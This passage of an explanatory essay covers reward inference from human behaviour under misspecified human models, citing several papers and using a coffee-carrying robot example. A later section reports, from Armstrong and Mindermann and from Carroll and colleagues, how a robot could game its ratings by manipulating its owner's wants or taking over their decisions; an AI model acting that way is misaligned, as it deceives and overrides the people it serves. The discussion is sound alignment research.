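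average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × divergence

When data are unlimited, the reasoning is short:

1. The robot chooses the weights that give the person's actions the highest average log-probability.
2. At the true weights, the assumed model falls short of perfect prediction by exactly the divergence.
3. No weights can do better than perfect prediction, so the robot's weights improve on the true ones by at most the divergence.
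4. Because the curve bends by at least c, weights at a distance d from the peak score at least (c/2)d² below it.
5. Therefore (c/2)d² is at most the divergence.

If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.04, the weights are off by at most 0.2. Halving the divergence lowers that limit to 0.14. Hong and colleagues require the condition for both the person and the model, but the steps above need it only for the model, where an engineer can check it.

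The theorem's guarantee depends on c, which can be very small. Suppose people compare two trajectories that differ by 1 on a single feature, and β is 1. If the feature's weight is near zero, people are undecided and the curve bends by 0.25. If the weight is 5, they give the right answer 99.3% of the time and the curve bends by only 0.0066. A robot that considers weights up to 5 has to use the smaller figure for c, so the limit on its squared error is about 300 times the divergence. This is the familiar problem that people who answer very reliably reveal little about how strongly they feel.

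The condition can also fail without any odd habits. Hong and colleagues found a case in a three-by-three grid where moving up was the best action for low and high values of the reward parameter but not for those in between.

For some biases, the divergence itself can also be limited mathematically, but the limit can be too loose to use. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a real discount factor of 0.90 and an assumed one of 0.89, the limit is about 9, even though a model that assumes people act completely at random never has a divergence above about 1.6 with five actions.

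The experimental results are more encouraging than these limits. In three small grids, simulated people chose between a distant goal and a closer, less valuable stopping point. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. In both cases, small errors in the model of their behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The same was true in *Lunar Lander* when simulated players misjudged the thrusters or were still learning.

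Ten people then played a version of the game in which the landing pad's location was the unknown reward. They tended to crash before they moved far enough sideways, as if they hadn't allowed for gravity. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate these players and treated it as the true human. As they changed the robot's model of the player in steps, from nearly perfect to this imitation, the inferred location became more accurate.

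Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, and the model improved because the researchers mixed in more and more of the right answer. An engineer who adds one bias at a time doesn't have the right answer to mix in, so accounting for a person's short-sightedness while ignoring their optimism could make the model worse.

### Which errors a robot can tolerate

The type of error in a robot's model of the human can matter more than its size. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assume unlimited data and ask which of these errors leave the robot's conclusions intact. Their weaker standard is that the inferred and true rewards have the same best behaviour, and their stronger standard is that both rewards rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

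| What the robot assumes | Agrees about the best behaviour if | Ranks all behaviour correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| The person is perfect | The assumption is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| The person is noisily rational, with each action judged by its value under perfect play afterwards | The best action is always the likeliest, and no action is impossible | Nothing is wrong except β |
| The person maximises reward plus entropy, using soft values | No simple condition is known | Nothing is wrong except the weight on entropy, which acts like 1/β |

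The middle row supports using the most common model, because people don't have to follow the exponential formula, or any formula, as long as they do the best thing more often than anything else. Someone who slips occasionally meets this condition, but the person who plans two steps ahead and always uses the side table doesn't, because their most likely action is the wrong one.

A robot can still choose badly under the weaker standard. Suppose someone takes the wide route 60% of the time, the near route 25% and the middle route 15%, because when they slip, they usually fall back on an old habit of taking the near route. The robot correctly infers that the wide route is best, but also that the near route is second best. If a visitor's bag later blocks the wide route, the robot will carry the coffee past the laptop, even though the person would prefer the middle route.

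A wrong β does no harm here because a robot that can consider every reward function makes up for a β that is too high by shrinking all the rewards. The robot in the earlier example couldn't do this, because it had just two candidate reward functions, each with a fixed scale. So a β of 5 turned three imperfect demonstrations into strong evidence that the person didn't care.

The standards in the table are strict, because two reward functions count as different unless they agree completely. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead uses a distance between 0 and 1. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all behaviour the same way, 1 if they rank it in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. This distance also puts an upper limit on how much true reward the robot can lose.

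One objection to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use is that doubling every weight can move a reward function a long way without changing what anybody should do. Another is that a reward function with very small weights is close to its exact opposite by this measure, even though they reward opposite behaviour.

Under the new measure, any error in the assumed discount, however small, removes every guarantee of a distance below 0.5. In the tray example, a robot that assumes a discount of 0.9 can't rule out a reward function with 900 extra points for reaching the tray and 1,000 fewer for leaving it, because the loss is discounted to 900 and cancels the gain. If the person's discount is really 0.89, the loss counts as only 890, which leaves 10 points in favour of the tray and may outweigh everything else. A larger gain and loss would leave even more points, so no error is small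 enough to be safe. Researchers' estimates of people's discounts vary widely.

Errors in how the machine moves have the same effect. Suppose an arm drifts, so that the command "right" moves the cup straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another takes away 1 point if the cup goes straight and gives 2 points for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per command, so a person who knows about the drift behaves the same way under both. With an accurate arm, the command earns 1 point under the first and loses 1 point under the second.

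Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour. Someone who very slightly prefers the left side of the table goes left 50.1% of the time, and someone who very slightly prefers the right goes left 49.9% of the time, so a tiny error can make the robot confuse them. This mistake gets the largest possible distance, because the distance measures the loss relative to the most the person could have lost, even if they hardly care either way.

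These are worst cases, and they depend on allowing almost any reward function. A robot that scores only path length, tilt and time above the laptop cannot represent a reward that gives a bonus for reaching the tray and cancels it a moment later. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the set of reward functions might restore some guarantees, provided that the true one is still in the set. A short list of features therefore gives some protection against a slightly wrong human model, but makes it more likely that something the person cares about is missing. A neural network that scores whole videos is less likely to miss something, but gives less protection against errors in the human model.

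This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Hong and colleagues, who assumed a unique answer and tested rewards with a single unknown number. Under those conditions, a better human model led to a better reward. Without them, a small error in the human model may produce a large error in the inferred reward.

### Preferences that form or change along the way

So far, we have assumed that the person has a fixed reward function for the robot to find. Psychologists have doubted this for half a century. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. No single ranking of the two bets fits both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic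 later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the preference they construct.

The experiment with social security numbers supports the same conclusion, and Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions can change the values people report. If a robot asks its owner to compare two trajectories, and then asks how many seconds of delay they would accept to protect the laptop, the answers may imply different weights. The usual methods would treat the conflict as noise and lower β. But if the conflict has a consistent direction, more questions of the same two kinds won't average it out. The robot could at least detect the conflict and show the owner both answers.

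People may also have to find out what they like by trying it. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person repeatedly chooses among options whose rewards they don't know, and learns from what they get. A robot tries to help but sees only the choices. The researchers found that people who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because their choices may reveal less about the rewards they received.

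Suppose one route across the table works out well 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, and someone switches routes after every bad trip. Without help, they use the better route only 75% of the time. But a robot that knows their habit can tell from each choice how the last trip went, so it can soon estimate both rates and recommend the better route every time. Treating each switch as a change in what the person values would be a mistake.

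The robot can also change what people want. If it always passes 10 centimetres from the laptop and never spills, its owner may stop minding. The owner might have reasonably changed their mind, or might just have got used to a risk. A robot that learns from its owner's later ratings would score well in either case, so it could raise its ratings by making people easier to please.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot can have an incentive to change what its owner wants even if it assigns a low probability to the new wants being the ones that count. Suppose it can earn 10 points by serving the owner's present wants, or persuade the owner to want something very easy to provide, worth 100 points by the new standard and 9.5 by the old one. If the robot assigns a probability of just 1% to the new standard being right, persuasion has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4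 points, so it chooses persuasion. If the owner isn't fully rational, the robot also has an incentive to take over their decisions, because it can score more that way than by respecting them.

When an owner's wants change, nobody has found a simple rule for whether the earlier or the later wants should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when people's wants can change. Every definition either left the system with a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious, since a system that must never influence anybody, for instance, could hardly act at all.

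### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. In their view, a ranking of outcomes leaves out much of what people mean by their values, and using a single score means assuming that people can trade any value against any other. The owner of a grandmother's wooden bowl may have no rate at which they would accept a higher risk of staining it in return for a shorter robot path, but a robot that fits weights to their behaviour will produce one anyway.

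Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a robot that carries drinks in an office, one standard might be to keep liquids away from other people's belongings. The robot could follow this standard before seeing any demonstrations. The standard would also protect a visitor's laptop, even if the robot's owner doesn't care about it.

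There is still a good case for modelling preferences. Skalse and Abate distinguish between using an inferred reward to do a task well and using it to find out what somebody really wants. Only the second requires the reward to match the person's actual wants. A delivery robot falls somewhere in between, since its reward has to work on new tables but doesn't have to capture its owner's deepest values. Google Maps improved its recommended routes by inferring preferences from trips, without a theory of what makes a traveller's life go well.

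Preferences that people construct on the spot aren't necessarily arbitrary. Someone who has never thought about coffee near their laptop may form a sensible view when a robot asks, especially if it shows them what could happen. The critique is also much weaker for the tilt of a cup than for decisions about health or career, where people are more likely to change their minds and the values at stake are harder to compare.

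Standards also leave gaps. A rule to keep drinks away from other people's belongings doesn't specify a distance, or whether a closed laptop in a waterproof case counts. The people negotiating the rule have to express what they want, and someone has to interpret what they say. After they agree, the robot still has to learn from each owner how long a detour they will accept.
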